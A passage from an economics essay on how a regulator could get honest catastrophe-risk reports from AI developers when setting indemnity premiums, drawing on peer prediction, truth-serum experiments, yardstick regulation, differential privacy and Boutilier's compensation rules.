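| 51% | $25.5 billion | $24.5 billion |

With $100 billion of coverage, a developer saves $1 billion by reporting a risk of 0.5% instead of 1.5%. If those were the only two permitted reports, a developer that reported 0.5% under a similar bet on the catastrophe itself would lose $99.5 billion after a catastrophe and gain $0.5 billion in any other year. The bet on the peer's report is much smaller because the signal shifts the developer's expectation of that report by 20 percentage points, but its estimate of the catastrophe risk by only one. If the chance of a match fell to 50.5%, the signal would shift both by one point and the two bets would be the same size.

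The idea of using what people know about one another comes from auction theory. In *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, Cremer and McLean (1988) studied bidders who know things about each other that the seller doesn't. They identified the conditions under which the seller can design an auction that earns as much, on average, as if the seller knew what the object was worth to every bidder. The bet above works the same way, costing an honest developer nothing on average while taking away all that a dishonest one would gain.

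In theory, using more peers can make up for weak signals. Suppose a class of AI system is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and each expert's signal is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. Two signals then match only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52). But the majority view of a very large honest panel would almost always be right, so the developer's signal would match it 60% of the time. The agency could therefore cut the stakes from $13 billion and $12 billion to $3 billion and $2 billion by comparing the developer with the whole panel instead of one member. The reduction would be smaller if the experts tended to make the same mistakes, as they may well do if they read the same papers.

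A larger panel doesn't help with evidence that only the developer has. Suppose an internal test has convinced a developer that its new model is dangerous, and nobody outside the company has seen any related evidence. The developer then learns nothing from the result about how outsiders will answer. The chance of a match stays at 50% however many outsiders the agency asks, and no finite bet can make the developer reveal the result. Jurca and Faltings acknowledge that their payments may similarly fail when buyers have private information about the product's true quality. This is a serious problem for the indemnity, because developers' private information is the main reason to survey them.

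Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, raised a related difficulty about auctions when they found that Cremer and McLean's result depends on which beliefs the theory allows bidders to have. If two bidders can value the object differently and still expect the same of their rivals, no bet on the rivals can tell them apart. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026), which defines a "critical peer-score scale" for preventing false reports, rules out this case with a condition it calls predictive separation. Under this condition, every feasible false report goes with a different prediction about the other reports than the true report does.

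Restricting developers to two answers also causes trouble, because their beliefs can fall anywhere in between. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) finds that payments that keep people honest when they can form only two impressions generally fail when their impressions are more finely graded. People close to the dividing line may do better by misreporting. If the line between "low" and "high" were at 1%, a developer that believed its risk was 1.1% would expect much the same reports from its peers as one that believed 0.9%, but would still save the full $1 billion by reporting low.

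The necessary payments may also grow over time. Jurca and Faltings point out that as reviews of a product accumulate, each new experience changes a buyer's opinion less. Honest buyers who had a good experience and those who had a bad one then make nearly the same prediction about the next review, so the payments have to rise. On a review site, the gain from lying also falls, because one false review among thousands has little effect. A developer's saving from a lower risk estimate would not fall in this way unless its report also counted for less in its premium.

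### When the agency can only pay rewards

*Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2009) allows only payments of zero or more, because review sites usually can't fine their users. The same restriction would undermine the purpose of the premium, though an agency might prefer it because developers would object less to bonuses than to multibillion-dollar fines.

A developer with a high signal might owe a premium of $1.5 billion, which it could cut to $0.5 billion by reporting low. Lying would save it $1 billion, and the reward can't fall below zero, so an honest report must bring an expected reward of at least $1 billion. After the reward, the developer pays no more than $0.5 billion on average, which is the premium for a low-risk developer. To get an honest report, the agency has to give back the whole charge for the extra risk. The same is true in the plumber example, where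 an honest buyer who got good work expects a payment of 0.074, more than the 0.06 available from lying.

The agency can restore the difference between the two premiums only by paying low-risk developers too. Suppose it uses the bet in which signals match 60% of the time and adds $3 billion to every payment. A developer that reports high now gets $3 billion, and one that reports low gets $5 billion if the peer agrees and nothing otherwise. Nobody pays a fine, and an honest developer with either signal expects to receive $3 billion. A high-risk developer again pays $1 billion more than a low-risk one, but the treasury pays both, on average, more than their insurance costs. If the signals matched only 52% of the time, the reward would average $13 billion per developer.

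A compulsory entry fee of $3 billion would recover the money, but a developer that reported low and was paired with a peer that reported high would then be $3 billion worse off, just as it would be under a fine. Jurca and Faltings similarly conclude that when a review site charges a subscription fee, a risk-neutral user gets the fee back on average, but a cautious user minds the certain fee more than they value the uncertain reward.

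### Experiments with people who gain by lying

Weaver and Prelec tested the truth serum on people whom they also paid to exaggerate. In their first experiment, 133 people at two university campuses went through 72 names and terms from fields such as philosophy and the life sciences, and said which they recognised. Twenty-four did not exist, so anyone who claimed to recognise one was lying, careless or mistaken. Participants also estimated what share of the others would claim to recognise each item.

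Weaver and Prelec varied two incentives. Some participants received $25 if their truth-serum scores were in the top third, while the others had a one-in-three chance of winning $25 in a lottery. In each group, some participants also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise.

The second experiment involved 117 students, who took a 60-item survey online with 20 invented items. Those in the truth-serum groups received $1.50 per point on each item and saw immediately what each answer had earned. The payment for claiming to recognise an item rose to 25 cents. The table gives the share of invented items that participants claimed to recognise:

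| Incentives | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither incentive | 20% | 24% |
| Payment for claiming recognition | 42% | 55% |
| Truth serum | 14% | 13% |
| Truth serum and payment for claiming recognition | 14% | 16% |

Paying people to exaggerate roughly doubled false claims, and adding the truth serum eliminated almost all of that effect. In the second experiment, the rate of false claims among participants with both incentives fell by about 18 percentage points over the survey. These participants seem to have learned from their payments that exaggerating cost them money.

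These results are encouraging for the view that a large enough reward works, but Weaver and Prelec had made sure that the reward was large enough. In the first experiment, participants with both incentives could have gained $4.17 on average by claiming to recognise everything. Weaver and Prelec deliberately set the expected honesty reward higher, at $8.33 (a one-third chance of $25). Comparing these two figures overstates the incentive to be honest, because a liar might still have finished in the top third and won the bonus. Lying lost money on average only if it cut a participant's chance of the bonus by more than half. In the second experiment, claiming to recognise everything would have earned about 8 cents an item, while participants with both incentives actually earned 35 cents.

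So neither experiment included a group for whom lying paid better than honesty, and they can't show how quickly honesty declines when the reward is too small. Weaver and Prelec state that the payments must be large enough to overcome any competing incentive. Their results suggest that a reward worth more than $1 billion might work for a developer that could save $1 billion by lying, provided the developer believes in the reward.

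Most of this research relies on participants believing what they are told about the scoring, which is a weakness. In the first experiment, participants never saw how individual answers scored. Weaver and Prelec told them that the method rewards honesty, that an MIT professor had invented it and that *Science* had published it. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method and argues that most tests of the truth serum actually test the announcement. Students may trust the announcement when only a few dollars are at stake, but a developer with $1 billion at stake would hire economists to check it.

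Weaver and Prelec's third experiment comes closer to testing the scores themselves. They gave 27 people no explanation and no request for honesty, only the payment for each answer. False claims became less common as the survey went on, which suggests that people can learn from the scores alone. However, these participants were scored against the truth-serum group from the second experiment, who had already answered fairly honestly.

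Later experiments had more mixed results. Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, asked 3,854 people to toss a coin five times and paid them a cent for every head they reported. Honest reports would have been about 50% tails. The control group reported 43% tails, and people who also competed for a truth-serum bonus of 50 cents reported 47%. Some lying persisted even though the bonus was worth about 17 cents on average and nobody could gain more than 5 cents by lying. In a test with dice, the bonus also made reports more honest, but they were still far from fully honest. Lehmann considers coins and dice a poor test because everybody knows the odds and participants don't need to toss anything.

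A field experiment in India is more like the developer's situation, because people's reports about themselves could win them money. Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2020), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, asked 1,345 owners of very small businesses to rank themselves and a few neighbours on things like profits and household income. Half learned that the rankings would influence who received grants of $100. The correlation between the rankings and the true outcomes was 24% to 35% lower in that half, and people favoured themselves, their relatives and their close friends. Duarte's summary of the study gives the loss of accuracy as 27% to 35%.

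Hussam and colleagues also paid some participants through a version of the truth serum designed for small groups. Honest answers earned about 100 rupees extra on average, or two-thirds of a day's wage. The payments doubled the predictive power of what people reported about others but did little for what they reported about themselves, and a developer's estimate of its own risk is a self-report. Supporters of larger rewards could reply that 100 rupees was too little when a $100 grant was at stake, and the experiment can't rule that out.

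Peer-based scores have also done well with probability forecasts, which are closer to what the agency wants. Lehmann describes a 2021 experiment by Karger and colleagues, who gave 1,284 people ten forecasting tasks. People paid for matching the predictions of a separate group of proven forecasters did about as well as people paid for matching the real outcomes, and better than people with no incentive to be accurate. None of the participants stood to gain from a wrong forecast, though.

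Work from 2025 and 2026 appears to have used or extended these methods more than it has tested them on people. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) used a simplified truth serum in a survey, with a $5 bonus for the top 10% of scores, but did not measure whether the method made answers more honest. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* uses truth-serum scores to train language models not to tell users what they want to hear.

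*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) points out that existing guarantees of honesty assume each extra point is worth the same to the participant, which isn't true when, as in much of this practice, only the top third or top tenth gets a bonus. It also wouldn't be true for a developer close to bankruptcy. Similarly, *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) notes, citing earlier work by Robert, that a seller can no longer capture all of the bidders' gain if the bidders are risk-averse or have limited liability.

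### When the peers are other developers

Every calculation so far has assumed an honest peer. If the peer is another developer, it has the same reason to report low.

If the peer in the earlier bet with a 60% match reports low whatever its evidence, a developer with a high signal that also reports low saves $1 billion on its premium and wins $2 billion on the bet. Doubling the stakes would only double its winnings.

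A mixed group is more realistic. Suppose the agency draws the peer at random from a group in which a share d always reports low and everyone else is honest. A developer that falsely reports low then expects to lose (1 − 3d) × $1 billion on the bet. If 10% of the group always reports low, the expected loss is $700 million, and the agency can restore it to $1 billion by raising the stakes 43%. Once a third of the group always reports low, the expected loss is zero, and raising the stakes cannot prevent the lie. Weaker signals require a larger bet, and fewer low reporters are then enough to defeat it. With a 52% match, the expected loss falls to zero when only one member in thirteen always reports low.

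If the agency knew how many peers would lie, it could change the payment terms instead of just multiplying the amounts. With a 60% match and half the group always reporting low, a developer that reported low would have to pay $8 billion if the peer reported high and receive $2 billion if the peer reported low.

The truth serum is meant to correct for expected lies by asking participants to predict how others will answer. If everybody expects developers to report low, a low report is no more common than predicted and earns no bonus. Weaver and Prelec's first experiment gives some reason to doubt that this correction is reliable. One group was paid only for claiming to recognise items, not by truth-serum score, but Weaver and Prelec calculated what its scores would have been. Claiming to recognise an invented item would have scored 0.23 on average, against 0.08 for an honest denial. People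 had exaggerated more than the group predicted, so the truth serum would have rewarded the exaggeration. Weaver and Prelec suggest that participants may have persuaded themselves that they were not exaggerating, and so failed to realise how much others would.

People can also drift into dishonest answers without any outside gain. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues repeatedly gave online players one of two kinds of sweet and asked which kind they had got. In some games, three or four players took part for 20 or 30 rounds, and each player's payment depended on how the reports compared. Under one rule, for example, players would earn an average of $0.91 a round if all were honest, but $1.20 or $1.50 if all reported the same sweet every time. When uninformative answers like these paid more than honest ones, most players settled on them, although they couldn't talk to each other. When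 Gao and colleagues changed the payments to remove that advantage, players stopped coordinating but still did not become honest. Most players were honest throughout when their payments didn't depend on other players' reports.

Lehmann cautions that coordination was unusually easy in this game because players had many rounds to learn, and that honesty took no effort. A yearly survey would give developers fewer chances to learn, but the few leading developers would all gain from the same false answer, even without agreeing to report low.

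Theorists have found ways to make honest reporting the more profitable pattern. Jurca and Faltings (2009) propose comparing each report with at least four others and paying most when it agrees with all but one of them, so a group that gives identical answers earns less than an honest one. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) shows that for questions with two answers, a careful choice of scoring rule and a small change to the payments can make honest answers earn more than any other stable pattern. That comparison counts only the payments for reports, so an agency would still have to add each developer's premium saving to find out which pattern paid best.

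In reply, Trout proposes making developers a small minority among independent experts, joined where appropriate by insurers and government agencies. If five respondents in a hundred were developers that always reported low, the stakes would need to rise by only about 18% with a 60% match. With a 52% match, the stakes would need to nearly triple, and a developer that reported low would pay about $37 billion if its peer reported high.

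Independent experts may have their own reasons to bias their answers. Lehmann notes that advisers often care about the decision that follows from their advice. An expert who thinks AI companies are reckless might overstate the risk to raise the companies' premiums, and one who wants faster progress might understate it. These motives are probably weaker than a developer's incentive to save $1 billion, and their effects may partly cancel out.

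The larger panel also reduces what each developer can gain by lying. With a plain average of a hundred answers, a lie that would have saved $1 billion saves $10 million. The stakes fall in the same proportion, to about $35 million and $24 million with a 60% match, and to about $370 million and $340 million with a 52% match. At these levels, scaling the reward looks practical. Trout acknowledges that the truth serum needs more testing, and a trial with stakes of this size would be far more informative than another survey with a $25 bonus.

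But the agency gets these low figures by giving the developer's evidence only one-hundredth of the weight. The premium then depends almost entirely on what outside experts know, so it will reflect a system's risk poorly if they know little about that system. To use more of the developer's knowledge, the agency would have to give the developer's report more weight, and the stakes would rise in proportion. They would rise further if the developer had a kind of evidence that the outside experts did not share.

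## The view that a developer's report should not set its own premium

If a developer's report did not affect its own premium, the developer would save nothing by lowering its estimate, so the agency's reward would have no saving to offset. Both shading formulas give zero shading when the own-report weight w is zero, however small the reward. Trout suggests this separation as an alternative to a larger payout. With a reward scale of $1 million and the logarithmic rule, a developer that believed its risk was 1% would then report 1%, instead of the one in ten million it would report if its answer set its premium.

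The agency would still have to pay developers something for honest reports. In *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms*, a survey of contests in which the competitors also judge one another, Olckers and Walsh (2022) point out that people who can't affect their own result are indifferent between the truth and any other answer. A small score-based payment gives them a reason to prefer the truth, but a weak one. At a scale of $1 million, a developer that reports 0.5% when it believes the risk is 1% lowers its expected reward by about $1,900, which would hardly pay for the work of estimating the risk.

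### Calculating each fee from other people's reports

The agency asks every respondent for the yearly risk from each developer's systems. To set developer A's fee, it deletes A's answer about A, averages the remaining answers and multiplies the result by the coverage. It scores the deleted answer separately and pays A the small reward. Here is how that might look with two developers, three independent experts and $100 billion of coverage for each developer:

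| Respondent | Risk from A's systems | Risk from B's systems |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Developer B | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Expert 1 | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Expert 2 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Expert 3 | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Average of all five | 0.84% | 0.64% |
| Average without the developer's own answer | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Fee | $1 billion | $700 million |

If the agency had averaged all five answers, A would have paid $840 million. Its low estimate of its own risk would have saved it $160 million.

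Olckers and Walsh call a rule impartial if no participant's report can change their own chance of a prize, rank or grade. The fee calculation matches the simplest rule in their survey, which sets each person's grade using only other people's reports. A single prize is harder to award impartially. If each competitor nominates one other, no impartial rule can both guarantee the prize to someone all the others nominate and deny it to someone nobody nominates. Premiums avoid this problem because the agency can give any number of developers a low premium.

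The problem partly returns if the agency wants to raise a fixed sum, for example to fill an industry-funded pool. De Clippel, Moulin and Tideman (2008), in *Impartial division of a dollar*, studied how a group can divide a gain or a cost when each member judges only the relative shares of the others. They looked for rules that are impartial, meaning that no member's report affects its own share, and that adopt any division consistent with everyone's reports. With three members, only one rule meets both requirements, and it allocates less than the full sum whenever the reports conflict. With four or more, many such rules allocate exactly the full sum. One method splits the sum into equal parts, one for each member. For each part, it ignores that member's opinion, sets the other members' shares impartially, and assigns that member whatever is left over. Under these requirements, the agency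 could divide a fixed bill among four developers but not among three.

Economists have proposed the same separation for monopolies such as water companies and electricity networks. In *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, Shleifer (1985) suggested basing a regulated firm's price on the costs of identical firms, so that the firm keeps whatever it saves by becoming more efficient. In *Regulating Oligopolistic Competition*, Yang and Zentefis (2023) reach a related result for competing firms with private information about their costs. Their optimal policy includes taxes, subsidies and a cap on each firm's price that depends on its competitors' posted prices.

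Dijkstra, Haan and Mulder (2015), in *Design of Yardstick Competition and Consumer Prices*, compared basing a firm's price on all other firms' costs with basing it on a common average. In their model, when the average covers n firms, each firm's own costs have a weight of 1/n in its price, and the firm lets its costs rise above the socially best level by an amount proportional to 1/n. This excess disappears when the price depends only on other firms' costs. Firms could undo this by agreeing to keep their costs high, and an earlier experiment had found more collusion when prices excluded firms' own costs. But when Dijkstra and colleagues had people play the managers, excluding a firm's own costs gave the lowest prices overall.

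A utility regulator can audit costs, though, while an AI agency would be averaging opinions about risk. Shleifer's method also handles differences between firms only if the regulator can observe them, and AI developers may differ most in ways that outsiders can't see.

### What happens to the developer's private knowledge

Suppose outsiders put the yearly risk from a developer's systems at 0.5%, but an internal test has convinced the developer that it is 2%. With $100 billion of coverage, the fee is $500 million. If the developer is right, the government will pay out an average of $2 billion a year.

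The small reward gets the developer to report 2%, so the agency has good reason to think it is undercharging by $1.5 billion. But it can't raise the fee in response. If it did, developers would expect it to do so again and would report lower estimates. It could safely use the 2% only for decisions that don't affect the developer, such as how much money the government should set aside.

Giving the developer's report partial weight would quickly become expensive. At half weight, an honest report would raise the fee to $1.25 billion, so the developer would again have a reason to understate the risk. To keep the developer's report at 1.8% or above, the agency would need a logarithmic reward scale of about $440 billion, under which the developer would owe about $1.8 trillion after a catastrophe.

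The low fee also weakens the developer's incentive to make its systems safer, which was the reason for pricing by risk. A safeguard might cost $300 million a year and halve the risk from 2% to 1%, preventing an average of $1 billion a year in losses. The fee doesn't change if outsiders can't see the safeguard, and it falls by only $250 million if they see it and halve their own estimate, so the developer loses money by installing it in either case.

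Outsiders' overestimates of risk are easier to correct than their underestimates. A developer that believed its risk was 0.5% while outsiders said 2% would think it was overpaying by $1.5 billion, so it would want to show them its evidence. Evidence of low risk would therefore be more likely to affect the fee than evidence of high risk. Outsiders could allow for this by treating silence as a bad sign, but only if they knew which tests the developer had run and could check the results it showed them.

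Rival developers may be able to provide some of the information that a developer withholds. *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation*, a paper on regulated industries, repeats an argument from earlier work that competitors probably know something about what a firm is keeping from its regulator. AI companies that build similar systems may well find similar dangers, but they can't report the results of another developer's tests if they don't know about those tests.

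### How a report can still affect the premium

A small reward works only if the developer's report is almost completely separate from its premium. Suppose the report had a weight of just one hundred-thousandth in setting the premium. Lowering the report by one percentage point would then save the developer $10,000, and with a reward scale of $1 million, a developer that believed the risk was 1% would report about 0.5%. With a reward scale of $1 billion, the weight could be a thousand times larger before the developer halved its report, but the developer would owe more than $4 billion after a catastrophe.

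A common fee scale, such as the one Trout proposes, is the most obvious way for a developer's answer to affect its own fee, because every developer's answer helps set the scale. The agency can prevent this by calculating a separate scale for each developer, but companies with identical systems will then pay different fees. Suppose 18 experts' answers average 1%, developer A answers 0.2% and developer B answers 2%. A's scale leaves out its own low answer and B's leaves out its own high one, so A pays about $95 million more than B.

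A developer whose report can raise only its rivals' fees also has a reason to overstate the risk. Trout treats this incentive as a prisoner's dilemma that would help prevent collusion, but Olckers and Walsh cite a study in which employees gave lower ratings to colleagues competing with them for a promotion.

Publishing the reports would give developers another financial reason to report a low risk. A developer that publicly put its own risk at 2% could alarm customers and investors, and might help lawyers later show that it knew of the danger. Banks had a similar incentive with Libor, an interest-rate benchmark calculated from banks' estimates of their own borrowing costs, because a high estimate could make a bank look weak. Gandhi, Golez and colleagues (2018), in *Financial market misconduct and public enforcement*, studied submissions from 2001 to 2012 and found evidence consistent with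 banks adjusting them to appear creditworthy.

An official review in 2012 recommended waiting three months before publishing each bank's submissions. ICE Benchmark Administration's *Publication of Unembargoed LIBOR Submissions* explains that the delay removes this incentive and stops banks from using one another's latest figures to choose their own. Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 17th October 2012* (2012) includes a summary of the recommendations that also mentions reducing the opportunity for collusion. Three months would probably be too short for an AI developer. A bank's borrowing cost can change within days, but a system that its developer considered dangerous may still be in use three months later.

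Even if the agency doesn't publish the reports generally, it might want to show them to the other respondents so that a developer's knowledge could influence its fee. In the example above, outsiders who learned that the developer had reported 2% might move their own estimates halfway towards that figure, to 1.25%, the next year. The developer's fee would then rise by $750 million. Trout would fix the fee scale between surveys, but that would only delay the increase by a year. A developer that expected others to move halfway would have almost as much reason to understate its risk as one whose own report was openly given half the weight in setting its fee.

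*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) deals with a similar temptation. People forecast one after another, each seeing the earlier forecasts, and the market may close at random after any of them. The market pays the last few forecasters a flat fee and scores everyone else against the final forecast, which stands in for the truth. Early forecasters might gain by misleading the last one, so the market puts enough people with independent evidence between them that no early forecast has much influence on the last.

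This solution fails for a developer with unique evidence. If nobody else has seen anything like its internal test, later respondents will rely heavily on its report because they have little to weigh against it. The more the agency could learn from the developer, the more the developer could gain by misleading those respondents. Keeping the report sealed permanently removes this incentive, but then the fee never reflects what the developer knows.

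Rules for the whole industry are harder to separate from individual reports. Suppose the government requires extra testing from every developer if the average of 20 reports exceeds 1%. The testing would cost one developer $5 billion. That developer believes the risk is 2%, and the other 19 reports average 0.97%. An honest report brings the average to about 1.02% and triggers the rule. A report of 1.5% keeps the average just below 1% and saves the developer $5 billion, even though its report doesn't affect its fee. The agency could exclude each developer's own report when deciding whether the rule applies to that developer, but then the rule might apply to some developers and not others.

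### Averaging and noise

An agency that can't accept a premium that ignores the developer's own report could give that report a small weight. In a plain average of 20 respondents, the weight is 1/20, so a developer that lowers its report from 1% to 0.5% saves $25 million instead of $500 million. With one honest peer and a 60% chance of matching signals, the stakes of the bet in the previous section would shrink to $150 million and $100 million.

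A reward tied to the catastrophe would still be very large. Under the logarithmic rule, the reward scale needed to keep a 1% report above 0.9% falls from $890 billion to about $45 billion. The charge after a catastrophe falls from $4.2 trillion to about $210 billion, which is still twice the coverage. The agency would have to average about 4,200 respondents to bring the charge down to $1 billion.

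It could also discard extreme answers. According to *The LIBOR Scandal* (2013), the company that calculated Libor dropped the highest and lowest quarter of the banks' submissions and averaged the rest. This was meant to stop any one bank from manipulating the rate, but banks with contracts tied to Libor still had an incentive to submit false figures.

A discarded answer can still affect the average by changing which other answers count. Suppose the agency collects 20 reports and drops the five highest and the five lowest. The developer's honest 2% is the highest, so the agency drops it. If the developer reports zero instead, the agency drops that too, but it also drops one more high answer from somebody else and keeps one more low answer. If those two answers are 0.9% and 0.3%, the average of the ten that count falls by 0.06 percentage points and the developer saves $60 million. In a plain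 average, the same lie would have saved it $100 million. Trimming reduces the gain from lying here, but it also discards the honest 2%, the most informative answer in the survey.

Adding noise is a more systematic way to limit one person's influence. In a differentially private survey, the organiser adds a random number to the result so that no single answer can change the probability of any outcome by more than a factor of e^ε, where ε is a small number the organiser chooses. Pai and Roth explain in *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (2013) that this also limits the gain from lying. If the best and worst outcomes differ by one unit of value to a participant, no lie is worth more than about 2ε. The protection weakens when people collude, since a group of k participants has roughly k times the influence of one.

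If the premium is proportional to the average, adding noise does not further reduce the incentive to underreport. The random numbers cancel out over time, so a risk-neutral developer still expects the same saving from lowering its report. Noise is more useful for the industry-wide testing rule, where a tiny change in the average has a large effect. If the agency added noise with a typical size of half a percentage point, the false report in that example would lower the chance of triggering the rule only from about 52% to just under 50%. The expected gain would fall from $5 billion to about $120 million. But the rule would become much less accurate. Even if the average were only 0.5%, the agency would impose the extra testing 18% of the time.

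Noise has another drawback, which Pai and Roth trace to earlier work. If no report has much effect on the outcome, every answer, honest or not, is nearly the best choice. Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, address this by occasionally using a different rule that leaves people worse off if they lie. In their example, a government can afford two of three retraining programmes and asks people which they prefer. It usually makes a noisy choice that favours the most popular pair. Occasionally it picks a pair at random and sends each person to whichever of the two they ranked higher, so anyone who lied may end up in the programme they like less. The small scoring reward could discourage lying in a risk survey in the same way.

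Nissim and colleagues' method loses some accuracy, and the loss shrinks roughly as √(ln n / n) for n participants. Ignoring constants, the loss is 0.03 for 10,000 people and 0.39 for 20, on a scale where the best and worst results are one unit apart. They state that the method needs large populations to give a meaningful approximation.

Ghosh, Ligett and colleagues (2018), in *Buying Private Data without Verification*, found that the cost of honest answers can fall towards zero as the number of respondents grows. In their survey, which asks a sensitive yes-or-no question, the organiser adds noise to the count of yes answers and pays people according to how well their answers predict the noisy average of everyone else's. With more respondents, the organiser can add more noise to the count and still estimate the average equally well. Each answer then reveals less about the person who gave it,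 so people need less money to answer honestly.

How fast the payments fall depends on what people care about. In the basic version with n people, each payment falls in proportion to 1/n, so the total stays about the same. If people mind only how much an observer could infer about them, each payment can fall in proportion to 1/n², and the total approaches zero. For people with a stake in the result itself, such as a developer whose costs it determines, Ghosh and colleagues guarantee only the slower 1/n rate.

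The method also needs far more respondents than there are leading AI developers. If the estimate of a share must be within ten percentage points 95% of the time, the method's formula gives an ε of about 0.01 for 6,000 respondents, so one answer can change the probability of any result by only about 1%. With 20 respondents, ε is 3, and one answer can change that probability by a factor of 20, which is hardly any protection. The agency could recruit thousands of outside experts to get enough respondents, but then what the developers know would have almost no effect on the estimate.

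### Paying employees instead of the company

The agency could use employees' inside knowledge to set the fee, without relying on the company's report. It would ask, say, 100 of a developer's staff for sealed risk estimates, set the fee from the average, and pay each person for honesty.

An employee has much less to gain from a low fee than the company does. Someone who owns 0.01% of the equity would gain about $500,000 from a $5 billion saving if the company's value rose by the full amount. If that person's answer is one of 100, they would gain only about $5,000 by lying.

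The rewards also become affordable. If a company could save $1 billion by reporting a risk of 0.5% instead of 1.5%, one of these employees would gain $1,000 from the same lie. If honest peers' reports match 60% of the time, offsetting that gain would require an employee who reports low to pay $3,000 when an honest peer reports high and receive $2,000 when the peer reports low. A reward tied to the catastrophe would be harder to arrange, because the charge after a catastrophe would fall from $4.2 trillion to about $4.2 million, which is still more than most employees could pay.

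Paying employees also helps with evidence that nobody outside the company has seen. A developer can't use the result of an internal test to predict how outsiders will answer, but an engineer who has seen the result can predict the answers of colleagues who have seen it too. A peer-based score could therefore reward employees for reporting the result, as long as they expected one another to be honest. Colleagues who all own shares in the company may not expect that.

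The company still stands to save the full $5 billion. It could promise each of the 100 employees $10 million for a low answer and come out $4 billion ahead. Sealed reports make such bribes difficult because the company can't check what anyone answered, much as a secret ballot makes it difficult to buy votes. But the company can see its fee, so it could share 10% of any saving equally among the 100 employees. That would raise the value of one person's lie from $5,000 to $55,000 without anybody opening a sealed report. The agency would have to ban such bonuses, including ones the company described as rewards for controlling costs.

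Anonymity is also hard to maintain when the agency pays for answers. Ghosh and colleagues note that if an outsider can see a person's payment, no survey can both protect that person's answer and reward honesty, since the payment has to depend on the answer. An employer that obtained bank statements or tax records might work out who had reported a high risk. In a small group, the fee could also reveal someone's answer. If ten employees answer and managers know what nine of them reported, they can calculate the tenth answer from the average.

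Even a small chance of exposure could outweigh the reward. An employee who earns $500,000 a year and thinks an honest answer has a 5% chance of costing them a year's pay faces an expected loss of $25,000. The agency would have to raise its payments to cover that loss, and larger payments would be harder to hide.

Governments sometimes pay individuals large sums for inside information. Catchpole reports in *Whistle Stop* that the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission awarded a record $200 million to a former Deutsche Bank employee for information about the manipulation of Libor. An award of that size could make up for a lost career. However, it was for information about past misconduct, which investigators could check against the bank's records. They could not check an engineer's opinion that the risk is 2% rather than 0.5% in the same way.

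A company could also skew the survey without pressuring anyone, by limiting who sees the results of its most worrying tests. If only five people knew about a test and none of them was among the 100 respondents, every respondent could answer honestly and the fee would still be too low. The agency could ask to survey the people who ran the tests, but it would have to know that the tests existed, and a group of five would have little anonymity.

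## The view that the regulator should refund what honesty costs

An agency could base a developer's premium on its own risk report, then refund whatever the developer lost by being honest. Boutilier worked out how to do this for any decision that depends on a forecast. The method needs only a small reward for accuracy, because the refund removes the developer's reason to lie, but the refund also defeats most of the premium's purpose.

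### Boutilier's compensation rule

In Boutilier's model, the decision-maker has a policy that assigns a decision to every possible forecast, and knows how much the expert values each decision. For a risk-priced premium, the decision is the size of the premium, and its value to the developer is minus that amount.

A compensation rule is a payment that depends on the report and the outcome, as a scoring rule is, but the expert also cares about the decision. Boutilier proves that a compensation rule makes honesty the best policy exactly when it has this form:

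compensation = proper score − value to the expert of the decision that the report triggers

Under such a rule, the expert receives the compensation and also gains the value of the decision. The compensation is a proper score minus that value, so the expert's total is just the proper score, which is highest on average for an honest report.

No other rule works. Under any compensation rule that makes honesty best, the compensation plus the value of the decision depends only on the report and the outcome, and it is highest on average for an honest report. This total is by definition a proper score, so the compensation must be a proper score minus the value of the decision, which is the required form.

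If the agency knows exactly what the developer stands to gain from a lower estimate, the score no longer has to outweigh that gain. It can be as small as the agency likes, so the reward scales in the trillions are unnecessary.

### Three premium bands

Suppose the agency charges developers with $100 billion of coverage a premium in three bands, based on the risk they report: $250 million for a risk below 0.5%, $1 billion from 0.5% up to 1.5%, and $2 billion for anything higher. The agency also pays a logarithmic score with a reward scale of $100 million. If the agency paid only this score, a developer that believes its risk is 2% would save $1.75 billion in premium by reporting 0.2% and lose only about $2.8 million in expected reward.

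Now the agency refunds the part of each premium above the lowest one. The table shows the score plus the refund, and a minus sign means the developer pays the agency.

| Reported risk | Premium | Refund and score, no catastrophe | Refund and score, after a catastrophe | Expected total cost if the developer believes 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $250 million | −$0.2 million | −$621 million | $262.6 million |
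| 1% | $1,000 million | $749 million | $289 million | $260.2 million |
| 2% | $2,000 million | $1,748 million | $1,359 million | $259.8 million |

The honest report is now the cheapest. It costs about $400,000 less than a report of 1% and $2.8 million less than a report of 0.2%. Without the score, every report would cost $250 million, and the developer would have no reason to prefer the truth. Boutilier begins with a pure refund of this kind and calls it proper but not strictly proper for that reason.

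### Developers that may decline to report

Boutilier adds two conditions for a scheme that experts can refuse to join. Weak participation requires that an honest expert never expects negative compensation. Strong participation requires that an honest expert does at least as well as it would under its favourite decision, since it may think it could get that decision by staying silent.

The table narrowly fails the weak condition. A developer that believes its risk is 0.2% receives no refund and expects to lose about $1.4 million on its score. Adding a little over $3 million to every payment would satisfy the condition for any belief. The strong condition costs more to satisfy, because a developer that believes its risk is 2% expects to pay $9.8 million more than the lowest premium. Satisfying it for every possible belief would take about $69 million per developer.

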